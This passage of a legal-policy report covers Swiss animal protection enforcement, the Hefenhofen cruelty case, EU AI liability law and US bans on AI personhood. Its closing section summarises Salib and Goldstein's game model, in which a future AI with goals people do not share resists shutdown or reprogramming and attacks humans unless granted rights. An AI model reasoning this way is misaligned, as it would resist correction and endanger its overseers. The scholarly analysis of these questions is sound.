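The total rose by 157 cases, or 42%, in 2003, the year Swiss law stopped classifying animals as things, and fell by 77 the next year. St Gallen alone accounted for 84 of the additional cases, and its count almost halved in 2004. Zurich had fewer cases in 2003 than in 2002. The legal category changed in every canton on the same day, so it cannot explain why cases rose in some cantons and fell in others.

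The change in animals' legal status on 1 April 2003 might explain part of the rise in the other 24 cantons, where cases went from 175 to 259 and most of that increase lasted into 2004. But annual totals do not show whether the rise began before or after the change, and some of the 2003 decisions must have concerned acts from 2002. The total also rose more sharply in 1999, by 80%, with Zurich going from 26 cases to 160, although the law on the status of animals had not changed.

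Changes in reporting can easily produce jumps of this size. By 2004 the federal office had never received a decision from the canton of Uri. Valais had sent five in ten years and Geneva four, but in 2021 alone Valais sent 77 and Geneva 36. Geneva's low earlier figure is unlikely to mean that people there rarely mistreated animals. Even in Zurich, which had the most cases, 46 of the 142 cases in 2004 had never reached the federal office, and TIR knew of them only because the lawyer for animals passed them on. BLV still cannot check whether cantons send all their decisions.

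Under the 2005 Act, courts also stopped requiring considerable suffering for neglect to be an offence. Bolliger and colleagues expected the new Act to oblige enforcement officials to report deliberate cruelty to prosecutors. Dog owners who skipped compulsory training courses broke an animal protection rule, so the end of that requirement probably explains part of the fall from 2,368 cases in 2016 to 1,679 in 2017. Several cantons also set up specialist police units, which can find cases that an ordinary patrol would miss.

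The declaration may have changed attitudes slowly, over many years. It would then have contributed to the tenfold increase in cases since 1995 without causing a sudden break in the numbers. These statistics cannot rule that out, because every other cause of the increase operated in the same years. TIR says in Welt der Tiere that it played a major part in taking animals out of the class of things, but it does not make this argument about slow change there. It says that enforcement has improved markedly since the first federal Act came into force in 1981, and it credits specialist units for the better results in some cantons.

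### What offenders pay

Welt der Tiere puts the average fine for minor offences at about 400 francs, against a maximum of 20,000, and calls such penalties far too mild. TIR campaigns for animals, so its claims need checking against official figures. TIR says it has recently added just under 2,000 cases a year to its database, which matches the federal totals for 2019 to 2021.

TIR's figure of 400 francs is lower than the federal average, which BLV reports as 729 francs for 2021 and 676 for 2020. The two averages probably cover different cases, since TIR's refers to minor offences and the federal one covers every fine in an animal protection case, including those for cruelty. Courts can impose a fine together with a monetary penalty. In 2021 the two kinds of penalty together outnumbered convictions by more than 500, so courts must have combined them in at least 500 cases. In just under a third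 of convictions, the court also punished the offender for breaking another law, such as those on weapons or animal diseases, which pushed the penalties up.

A few large fines also raise the average, so the distribution is more informative.

| Fine in 2021 (francs) | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 121 | 8% |
| 101 to 250 | 246 | 16% |
| 251 to 500 | 610 | 39% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 374 | 24% |
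| 1,001 to 2,500 | 176 | 11% |
| Over 2,500 | 49 | 3% |

The median of the 1,576 fines was between 251 and 500 francs. TIR's figure of 400 francs is therefore a fair description of a typical fine, though it is not the average. Either way, offenders pay a small fraction of the maximum.

The comparison with the maximum is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems, because Parliament set the maximum for the worst cases and many of these fines are for using a barbed hook or letting a dog run off. The penalties for cruelty are a better test. In 2021 the authorities found 721 breaches of the article on cruelty, 531 of them deliberate. They imposed 602 monetary penalties in animal protection cases but suspended 546 of them, so those offenders pay only if they reoffend during a probation period. The suspended penalties averaged 41 daily units out of a possible 180, and the unsuspended ones averaged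 80. Prison is very rare even for deliberate cruelty. Eighteen people received prison sentences, eight of them unsuspended, and some of these sentences may have been mainly for other crimes.

TIR makes two further complaints that cannot be checked against the statistics. It says that authorities often treat cruelty as a minor offence because they do not know the law well enough. The federal figures record only which article the authority applied, so they would contain any such mistake. It also says that courts hardly consider how many animals suffered, but the federal office does not count the animals.

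The article's complaint about dropped cases is easier to check. Nationally, 85.5% of the proceedings reported for 2021 ended in a conviction. Prosecutors dropped 175 cases and declined to open 74 more. Zurich's recent results are similar. Veterinäramt Kanton Zürich's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the canton's veterinary office, lists 233 final convictions, two acquittals and 27 dropped cases. It gives both 10 and 27 as the number of cases that the authorities declined to open, so between 81% and 86% ended in a conviction. Most animal protection cases that reach the statistics therefore end in a conviction. More offences probably go unpunished because nobody reports them. TIR thinks there are many unreported offences, since most offences happen behind closed doors and Switzerland has millions of animals. This is plausible, but unreported offences can't be counted.

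### Hefenhofen

In 2004 the canton of Thurgau reported no animal protection cases. According to Welt der Tiere, the authorities were already finding violations on a farm in the Thurgau village of Hefenhofen, and continued to for about 15 years. The farmer bred and traded horses, and courts had convicted him several times of cruelty and other crimes. The article argues that hardly anyone better met the conditions for a ban on keeping animals.

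On 8 August 2017 the army helped clear the farm, after the press published photographs of dead and dying horses. The authorities seized more than 200 animals, including about 90 horses, 100 pigs, 50 cattle, a dozen sheep, three goats and some llamas. Many were badly neglected.

An independent inquiry into the Hefenhofen animal cruelty case blamed the cantonal government for wrong decisions and inadequate measures. The abuses had been known since 2007, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities blamed for mishandling animal cruelty case*, but the veterinary office and the police disagreed about how to stop a man who had threatened and attacked officers. The cantonal government rejected parts of the criticism. Vanessa Gerritsen, a TIR lawyer who sat on the inquiry, said in Stäubli's *Der Fall Hefenhofen hat das Vollzugsdefizit im Tierschutzbereich eindrücklich aufgezeigt* (2024) that the case showed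 the full range of problems in Swiss enforcement.

Prosecutors also charged the former head of the veterinary office, but a court acquitted him. His lawyer argued that the office had repeatedly tried to calm the farmer down without support from other authorities, including the police (The Swiss Times' *Ex-head of Thurgau veterinary office acquitted in Hefenhofen case*). The two explanations largely agree. The law allowed the canton to take the animals away, but its officials failed to act together until the photographs appeared.

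In March 2023 the farmer stood trial before the district court in Arbon, where the prosecution sought six and a half years in prison. Swissinfo reported that the court convicted him on several counts of cruelty, acquitted him of most charges, and gave him a suspended sentence of eight months. The court had ruled most of the evidence inadmissible, including the photographs of the horses. Aeschlimann (2023), in *Tiere haben bessere Anwälte verdient*, blamed the prosecutors for documenting the clearance of the farm far too poorly and concluded that Switzerland needed a lawyer for animals again.

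A lawyer with the same powers as Zurich's animal lawyer might have asked for better documentation, but could not have forced the veterinary office to seize the horses or impose a ban years earlier.

The prosecution appealed. In March 2025 Thurgau's High Court decided that the evidence from the 2017 clearance was admissible after all and sent the main charges back to Arbon for a new trial (bluewin's *The Hefenhofen TG animal welfare case goes back to the district court* (2025)). The press does not appear to have reported a new judgment since then, and the main charges still have no final verdict more than nine years after the army arrived.

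The farmer lost his farm through separate debt enforcement proceedings. The debt enforcement office auctioned it in December 2023, and in September 2024 the Arbon court ordered him to leave, though he could still appeal (The Swiss Times' *Arbon TG district court orders court eviction in Hefenhofen* (2024)).

Swiss law had declared for 14 years that animals are not things when the authorities cleared the farm. The declaration did not make them act sooner, and it was irrelevant to the argument about evidence, which concerned how the state may prove a crime.

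### Specialist police and prosecutors

Welt der Tiere highlights five cantons that have specialists in animal cases. Bern's cantonal police have a unit for crimes against animals, and the cantonal police of Aargau and Solothurn have specialists. The canton of Zurich has a police department for animal and environmental protection, and the city forces of Zurich and Winterthur have their own units. St Gallen assigns animal cases to specialist prosecutors. The veterinary authorities of Bern, Zurich and St Gallen also have party rights. Other cantons employ some specialists too, according to the article.

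According to TIR, which reads and summarises decisions from the whole country, these cantons make the usual mistakes less often. Their decisions are frequently longer and better reasoned. The article does not give the numbers behind this judgment. Better-written decisions make it easier to see what an authority did and why, so they may make a better impression even if the outcomes are similar.

The federal figures for 2021 allow a rough comparison of outcomes.

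| | Bern, Zurich, St Gallen, Aargau, Solothurn | Other 21 cantons |
|---|---|---|
| Reported decisions | 1,016 | 915 |
| Convictions | 857 | 793 |
| Dropped or never opened | 137 | 112 |
| Acquittals and quashed decisions | 22 | 10 |
| Share ending in conviction | 84% | 87% |

The five cantons produced 53% of the decisions, modestly more than their share of the population, which is a little under half. Their share of convictions is slightly lower, but this does not necessarily mean that they enforce the law worse, since specialists may pursue harder cases. Some other cantons may also fail to report the cases they drop, since Geneva reported 36 decisions, all convictions, and Vaud reported 159 convictions out of 162 decisions.

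Cantons differ a lot within each group. Lucerne is not among the five but reported 168 decisions in 2021, as many as St Gallen, which has more inhabitants. Solothurn's total fell from 85 to 28 in one year. TIR's list describes the structures as of 2026, so some of the units may be newer than these figures.

It is also unclear whether specialists improve enforcement or whether cantons that already care about it are more likely to hire them. St Gallen had the most cases per inhabitant between 1995 and 2004, and Zurich was fourth. A fair test would compare the same canton before and after it created a unit, using the date of the change and complete reporting for both periods. The published statistics are not good enough for that.

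The strongest argument for specialists is that they could plausibly have prevented the main failures in Hefenhofen. A police unit that regularly works with vets is more likely to support them against a violent owner and to take photographs of a dying horse that a court will accept. But specialists did not prevent another large case, in Ramiswil in the canton of Solothurn. In autumn 2025 the authorities there seized more than 40 horses and two goats and had 120 dogs put down. Stiftung für das Tier im Recht's *Jahresbericht 2025* criticises the authorities' lack of transparency. The foundation and two other organisations wrote an open letter, signed by 77 more, asking the federal government for better information for people who report abuse and closer cooperation between authorities and animal protection groups.

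Zurich shows more clearly how inspections lead to cases. Its veterinary office had 73 permanent staff at the end of 2025 and spent 15.7 million francs that year on all its duties, from animal diseases to meat inspection. It increased its inspections of animal experiments that year. It also changed its approach after the canton's High Court, in May 2024, narrowly interpreted a rule that requires prosecutors to get permission to pursue public officials. Veterinäramt Kanton Zürich reports that this led to ten new criminal proceedings, all still undecided.

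## Electronic persons in Europe and personhood bans in American states

When Switzerland took animals out of the legal class of things, it did not change the rules on liability for the harm they cause. By contrast, the European Parliament was mainly concerned with compensating victims in its resolution of 16 February 2017 on robots, and this led it to ask whether robots needed their own legal category.

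### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's non-binding resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive on liability for robots.

The European Parliament feared that some victims would have nobody to sue. Under the rules of the time, a victim could claim from a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and prevented what the robot did. A robot that learns from experience might do something none of them could have foreseen. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products offered strict liability, but victims still had to prove both the defect and its link to the damage, and Parliament thought the directive would not be enough for robots of this kind. Parliament also argued that the more autonomous robots became, the harder it would be to see them as simple tools of their manufacturers, owners or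 users.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of handling damage caused by robots. Makers or owners might have to insure their robots, as car owners do. A fund could compensate victims when insurance did not cover the damage, and people who paid into it could have limited liability. A public register could show which fund covered each robot. The last option was a special legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

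The passage on electronic persons in the European Parliament's resolution gives them a duty to pay and mentions no rights, which is closer to partial legal capacity than to the position of a human being or a company. Parliament's description of a smart robot also required some physical body, so a chatbot would not have qualified. Under the resolution, responsibility had to lie with a human, at least for the time being, and a trainer's responsibility should increase with the time spent training the robot.

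### What the experts objected to

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create an electronic legal person, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018). More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics signed it. The signatories called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and warned that it could breach human rights, as Euronews (2018) reported. They also accused Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots were. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* explained that the new status would shift responsibility for harm from the owner or manufacturer to the robot.

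The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered the idea more carefully in November 2019. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, accepts that a legal person could in theory have only duties. But a duty to pay damages has no value unless the debtor owns something, so somebody would have to provide each electronic person with money or insurance.

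The group used the example of a driverless car that is itself liable for the injuries it causes. If those injuries cost 900,000 euros and the car's fund holds 300,000, the victim is 600,000 euros short and will try to recover the rest from whoever profits from the car. With companies, courts call this piercing the corporate veil, and the group expected victims to try to pierce an "electronic veil" in the same way. If the fund holds the full 900,000 because somebody has paid the premiums, the victim receives exactly what an insured owner would have paid, so making the car a person makes no difference to the compensation.

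The European Parliament had partly foreseen the problem, since its list of options included funds and a register. But a fund can pay victims without the robot being a legal person. The option of limiting contributors' liability also made the experts' worry about a cap more pressing.

The group thought that harm from even fully autonomous technology could nearly always be traced to people or companies. It recommended strict liability for whoever controls the risk of a dangerous technology, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces, and benefits from its operation. If an owner decides when a car drives but a company keeps updating its software, the group thought whichever of them has more control over the risk should be liable. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1978, when it held the rider of a hired horse liable instead of the stable owner.

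### Parliament changes its position

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament dropped the idea of electronic personhood. Its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) declared that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. In 2017 Parliament had worried that a harmful act might be impossible to trace to a particular human decision. It now answered that in such cases the law can still hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

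This time Parliament attached a draft regulation. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have faced strict liability of up to two million euros for death or injury, with compulsory insurance. Operators of other systems would have had to pay unless they proved that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed every available update. The second rule closely resembles Swiss keeper liability, where the keeper likewise has to prove due care. Parliament also cited animals, alongside cars, as a risk for which many countries already impose strict liability.

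The draft also said that operators could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. Within four years, Parliament had gone from treating autonomy as a possible reason for a new legal category to rejecting it as a defense.

### Software becomes a product

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, but only one became law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must update their laws to comply by 9 December of that year, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

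The directive's central change for AI is that its definition of "product", which covers any movable object, now expressly includes software. DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice on the directive's publication, points out that the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially. The EU thus added software to a legal class, whereas Swiss lawmakers removed animals from one. The EU's change applies only for the purposes of a single statute, and it gave victims new rights.

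Suppose a delivery robot swerves on the pavement and breaks a woman's leg. Its maker sold it in 2027 and sent it a software update the week before the accident.

She can claim from the maker even though she bought nothing from it. If another firm supplied defective navigation software, she can also claim from that firm, and each is liable for the whole sum. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative or, if there is neither, from the company that handled warehousing and dispatch. A distributor is liable only if nobody higher up the chain can be identified in the EU and the distributor does not name such a firm, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

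This list does not include the courier firm that runs the robot. The firm would count as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the robot before putting it into service. To claim from the firm as the robot's operator, she has to use national law, which often requires her to prove fault.

A claimant suing the maker has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. The court can presume the defect and the causal link.

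| What she has to prove | When the court presumes it |
|---|---|
| Damage | Never |
| Defect | The maker withholds evidence that it has to disclose, or the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| Causal link | She has established the defect, and the injury is typical of it |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and she shows that the defect or the link is likely |

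The right to evidence may matter most in practice. Once the injured person has made her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. Swerving into a pedestrian on an ordinary pavement may in any case be an obvious malfunction.

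The maker can rebut each presumption. It can also try to prove that the defect probably arose after the sale, but this defence fails if the cause was software or an update within the maker's control. The maker also can't easily blame the robot's learning, because courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective.

Part of the problem Parliament raised in 2017 remains unsolved, because a maker does not have to pay if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. If an AI system fails in a way that no test available at the time could have revealed, the victim may still receive nothing. The 2019 expert group had advised against allowing this defence for new digital technologies.

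The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to private property or data, and only human beings can claim compensation. A job applicant rejected by a faulty AI system has no claim under it, nor does a company that loses money through bad automated advice.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue on other grounds, including fault. It would have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's conduct caused the damage, and let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The woman with the broken leg could have used it against the courier firm.

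The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris, but adds that the proposal already had poor prospects. In May the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Official Journal published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

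Each country's own law therefore still governs claims against operators. Victims gained a broader definition and a set of presumptions but lost another presumption. None of these changes involved legal personality.

### Idaho and Utah

American states have begun to explicitly ban AI personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022 and Utah the second in 2024, as Matthew Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts. Liebman, a law professor who chairs the Justice for Animals Program at the University of San Francisco, focuses on animals because both laws deny them personhood too.

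Under the Idaho statute, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". The first draft said "animals" rather than "nonhuman animals" and did not mention companies. Humans are animals, and a corporation is arguably an inanimate object, so the draft threatened the personhood of both. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, introduced a new version within a week. The final text protects the status of companies, municipalities and other bodies that Idaho recognised before July 2022.

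AI was a side issue in the hearings. Nichols told a Senate committee that the farming industry had raised the matter because it feared personhood for animals would interfere with its business. Asked for examples of harm elsewhere, she mentioned an orangutan that had supposedly kept its personhood when it moved to Florida, and a planned Texas brothel whose robots were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman considers such examples apocryphal. Senator Lee Heider warned that without the bill a person who kicked a cat could be arrested for kicking a human. Swiss experience since 2003 does not support that fear, although Swiss law never made animals persons.

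Idaho's 2022 ban on AI personhood would change little if a delivery robot swerved and broke a woman's leg in Boise. She would sue the courier firm and the maker, as she would have done before the ban. Idaho placed the ban in a chapter on the parties to civil actions, and its clearest effect is that a robot cannot be a party, but she would have had little reason to sue the robot anyway, since it owns nothing. The courier firm could still argue that it had taken reasonable care and could not have foreseen the swerve. The ban does not address that defence, which does not depend on the robot being a person.

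Utah's law is more precise. Public bodies, including the courts, the legislature, local governments and many agencies, may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" anything on a list that includes AI, nonhuman animals, weather and astronomical objects. The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either a human individual or any other legal person, such as a company.

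A Utah court therefore could not order the robot to pay. It could also reject, without considering the arguments, a defendant's claim that an AI system is a separate legal entity. The victim would still need to prove the same things against the same companies and would receive the same amount.

Idaho or Utah could copy the Swiss Civil Code and keep its ban on AI personhood. Article 641a took animals out of the class of things without making them persons, and either state could do the same for AI systems. It is less clear whether Utah could give an AI system a single right or duty. During the debate, Senator Michael Kennedy thought the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake substantive rights as long as it did not call the lake a person. The statute's definition refers to "the legal rights and obligations" of persons in general, so it is open to argument how many of them amount to personhood.

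### Later laws and bills

Lists of the states with bans differ. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* names Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. But Liebman shows that North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition from its 2023 bill before passing it, leaving a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes. The original ban extended even to corporations. The bill's sponsor, Representative Cole Christensen, said he introduced it because groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to do away with legislatures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*.

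Tennessee's bill was still pending when The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* was published at the end of June 2026. The article also listed bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and reported that Oklahoma's House of Representatives had passed one in March by 94 votes to 2.

The newer bills focus on AI and go further. According to AI Frontiers, those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin call AI systems "non-sentient entities" and deny that they are conscious or self-aware. They also list things an AI system cannot do, such as marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for a harm.

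The last item affects liability only by ruling out one possible defendant. The woman with the broken leg would still need a rule on who must pay and what she has to prove. The clauses on consciousness would not affect her claim, since no element of it depends on what the robot feels.

### California bars an excuse

California took a different approach with Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (section 1714.46, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). The law does not mention personhood or things. Its wording is almost the same as that of the European Parliament's unsuccessful draft of 2020.

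The bill's background is an argument that Air Canada made to a tribunal in British Columbia. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt 812.02 dollars in damages and fees. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) cites the case and acknowledges that no defendant is known to have succeeded with such a defence.

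The Air Canada case also helps show what a personhood ban adds. Utah's statute would have defeated the airline's argument, but the Canadian tribunal rejected the argument without such a law because it thought it obvious that a company is responsible for the information on its own website.

TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate amended it in September 2025 to address this objection. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

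If the woman had broken her leg in Sacramento, the courier firm could not defend itself by saying that the robot decided to swerve. It could still argue that nobody could have predicted the swerve. In many cases the two arguments will rest on the same facts, so courts will have to decide how far the ban on the first argument extends. According to the analysis for the Senate, plaintiffs were expected to win more often and file more suits, but the increase could not be estimated.

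AB 316 also leaves the burden of proof unchanged. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show what the firm did wrong. The Swiss brewery whose horse bolted lost because it could not clear up a doubt about its driver's care, whereas under California's ordinary negligence rule that doubt would count against the injured person.

The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law is simple, and it may prove less powerful than that description suggests, but unlike the bans in Idaho and Utah, it addresses an argument a defendant might plausibly make in court.

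### The dispute over the bans

Supporters of the bans do not want AI companies to use their products to avoid responsibility. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate*, the law professor Sital Kalantry explained that if a self-driving car were a person, an injured party might be unable to hold the company that made it responsible. The law professor Michael Froomkin agreed that personhood would let the people who build AI systems argue that they were not responsible for them, but he did not think this was the most pressing problem with AI.

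The 2019 expert group agreed with supporters of the bans that electronic persons would be bad for victims. But this harm can occur only if somebody grants personhood, and nobody in the United States was close to doing so. Liebman found no court or jurisdiction that had recognised AI as a person, apart from Saudi Arabia's announcement in 2017 that a robot called Sophia was a citizen. The Saudi government never released any documents for the announcement. In 2025 a US appeals court held, without needing a personhood ban, that an AI system could not be an author under the Copyright Act.

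The bans leave in place a more practical way for companies to limit their liability. A company can set up a subsidiary with few assets to operate the AI system and lose only the subsidiary if a victim wins in court. Idaho's statute expressly protects the personhood of corporations. Compulsory insurance would help victims of such a company more than a rule on who counts as a person.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the bans to religious belief and child safety as well as concern for human accountability. It argues that lawmakers cannot settle by vote whether AI can be conscious, and that they should avoid lasting decisions on personhood for now because it has potential benefits as well as drawbacks. In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry also criticises the reasoning behind the bans, tracing it to laws that declare embryos to be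 persons. Those laws tie personhood to human genetics, which cannot explain why companies have long been legal persons.

Liebman regards the Idaho and Utah laws as a backlash against campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, with AI included in the bans as well. He is most concerned about the effect on courts. American judges have repeatedly told animal advocates that only a legislature can extend personhood. The Idaho and Utah legislatures have now ruled it out in advance for every animal and AI system, after debates he considers full of misinformation. He urges judges elsewhere to decide such questions themselves. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organisation, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, partly for violating the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case in May as a dispute it could not decide, so no court has yet ruled on that argument.

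Lawmakers reasonably reply that personhood raises difficult questions, such as who would act as guardian, a point Utah representative Norm Thurston made in committee. A legislature can work out these details in a way that a judge deciding a single case cannot. But this is a better argument for a detailed statute than for a one-sentence prohibition.

A later legislature can repeal these laws by an ordinary vote, even in Utah, where the ban names the legislature itself, so The Regulatory Review is wrong to say that they close the question permanently. It is right to criticize them for having no expiry date, requiring no scientific review, and not distinguishing today's systems from later ones. Until a legislature acts, the bans bind the courts and city councils that would encounter a new kind of system first.

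## Proposals for a legal class between thing and person

Idaho and Utah ban AI personhood but not a legal class between thing and person. Scholars have proposed several versions of such a class for AI systems for two reasons. The rights and duties an AI system would get depend on the reason.

### Responsibility and protection

Some scholars want a new legal class to settle who is responsible for what AI systems do. A company may let an AI agent place orders and negotiate prices without knowing what it will agree to, and suppliers need to know whom the deal binds. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, calls such reasons instrumental because the new status would serve human interests. Other scholars want to protect the AI systems themselves, in case some can suffer.

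Switzerland changed the legal class of animals to protect them, and the campaign for the change described animals as sentient living beings. The country did not need a new class to settle who pays for a dog bite, because the keeper was already liable.

Responsibility and protection do not have to go together, since a company can owe debts without being able to suffer, and a calf can suffer without being able to owe debts. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) distinguishes legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions, from moral agency. Lawmakers could therefore let an AI system conclude contracts without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

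The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner compared animals with electronic agents in *Rights of Non-humans?* (2006). He thought rights for animals protect them from human society, whereas legal status for electronic agents creates powerful new actors from which society may need protection.

### Legal capacity in parts

Courts often treat personhood as all or nothing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) quotes a New York judge who found no "in-between" position when an animal rights group sought personhood for chimpanzees.

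In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki instead treats personhood as a bundle of separable elements, which he calls incidents. According to Novelli and colleagues, these include making contracts, owning property, suing, being protected from harm and answering for one's own wrongs. A healthy adult has all of these. A small child has the protections but cannot make contracts alone, and a company can make contracts and sue but cannot marry. On a narrower view, a single right or duty makes something a person. Protected animals, trees and rivers would then already be persons, which is not how most people see them.

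If Kurki is right, lawmakers can choose the elements of legal personhood one at a time. They could treat an AI system like a child, with protection but no power to make contracts, or like a company, with power to make contracts but less protection. Kurki has co-edited a book on the personhood of animals, AI and the unborn.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Personality* (2020), the German law professor Jan-Erik Schirmer proposes giving AI systems partial legal capacity, or *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*. In German law, an unborn child has this kind of capacity, for example, and can inherit if it is later born alive. Schirmer would give AI systems only the capacities they need to serve their users, such as making contracts on their behalf. He reverses the German rule that animals are not things but the law of things still applies to them. His statute would declare that AI systems are not persons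 but give them some of the capacities of persons.

Teubner's *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018) proposes partial legal capacity matched to particular risks, and none of its proposals are meant to benefit the AI systems. If a system acts on its own, the law would treat it as its user's assistant, so the user would be bound by its contracts and liable for its mistakes. If a person and a machine work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the law would treat the two as one association. If many connected systems cause harm and nobody can find the source, an industry fund would pay for the damage.

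Some legal systems already recognise entities between thing and person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to Spain's *entidades sin personalidad jurídica* (entities without legal personality). For example, an estate that no heir has yet accepted can be a taxpayer under Spanish law, although it is not a legal person.

### Duties without rights

Hernandez Delgado was responding to *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents. Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, explains why in the blog post *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025). The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so telling them to follow the law is currently like telling cows to follow it.

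The article therefore proposes a category of "legal actors", entities to which the law attributes actions and on which it imposes duties. A legal actor need not have any rights. Children, comatose patients and, in some countries, rivers are in the reverse position, because the law protects their interests but imposes few or no duties on them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an animal cannot break the law because it cannot reason about a rule and adjust its behaviour, whereas AI systems can already do this to some degree. They concede that we should blame the stabber and not the knife, but they think that if a knife could perceive that somebody was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

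The proposal is aimed especially at government use of AI agents. For example, an official might order an agent to break into a journalist's email account. A human subordinate might refuse, and could be prosecuted for obeying. Suing afterwards is often difficult because immunity rules protect the state and its officials. Under the proposal, the law would require developers to build agents that refuse such orders.

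They also answer the objection that many offences require intent, which a machine may lack. An intention can be understood as a disposition to pursue a goal and avoid what would frustrate it, and a system can have such a disposition whether or not it feels anything. Where this is uncertain, they would choose whichever legal test best protects people.

Most of the proposal's effect would come from the developers' duty, which lawmakers could impose without a new category. A Rhode Island bill of 2025, which the article cites, would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries if the model's conduct would have been a tort or a crime for an adult human. The bill would judge the model's conduct by a human standard without giving the model a duty of its own.

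The article acknowledges that slavery is a historical precedent for imposing duties without granting rights, and rejects it as a model. It adds that continuing to withhold rights from AI agents may be hard once they become important in society.

### The case for letting AI systems trade

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein start with rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They consider future AI systems that can carry out long-term plans and have goals that people do not share. Under current law such a system is property. Its owner will want to switch it off or reprogram it, and it will have reason to resist. They model this conflict as a game, with invented numbers for how well each side does.

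| AI's result / humans' result | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other side stays peaceful, it yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Threatening the AI system with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to destroy it.

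Salib and Goldstein then test protection modelled on animal welfare law, such as a right not to be needlessly deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make the system work for them, but they would have to treat it better. In the model, this moves a payoff of 1,500 from humans to an AI system that obeys, leaving the AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying than by fighting back, and humans still do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone.

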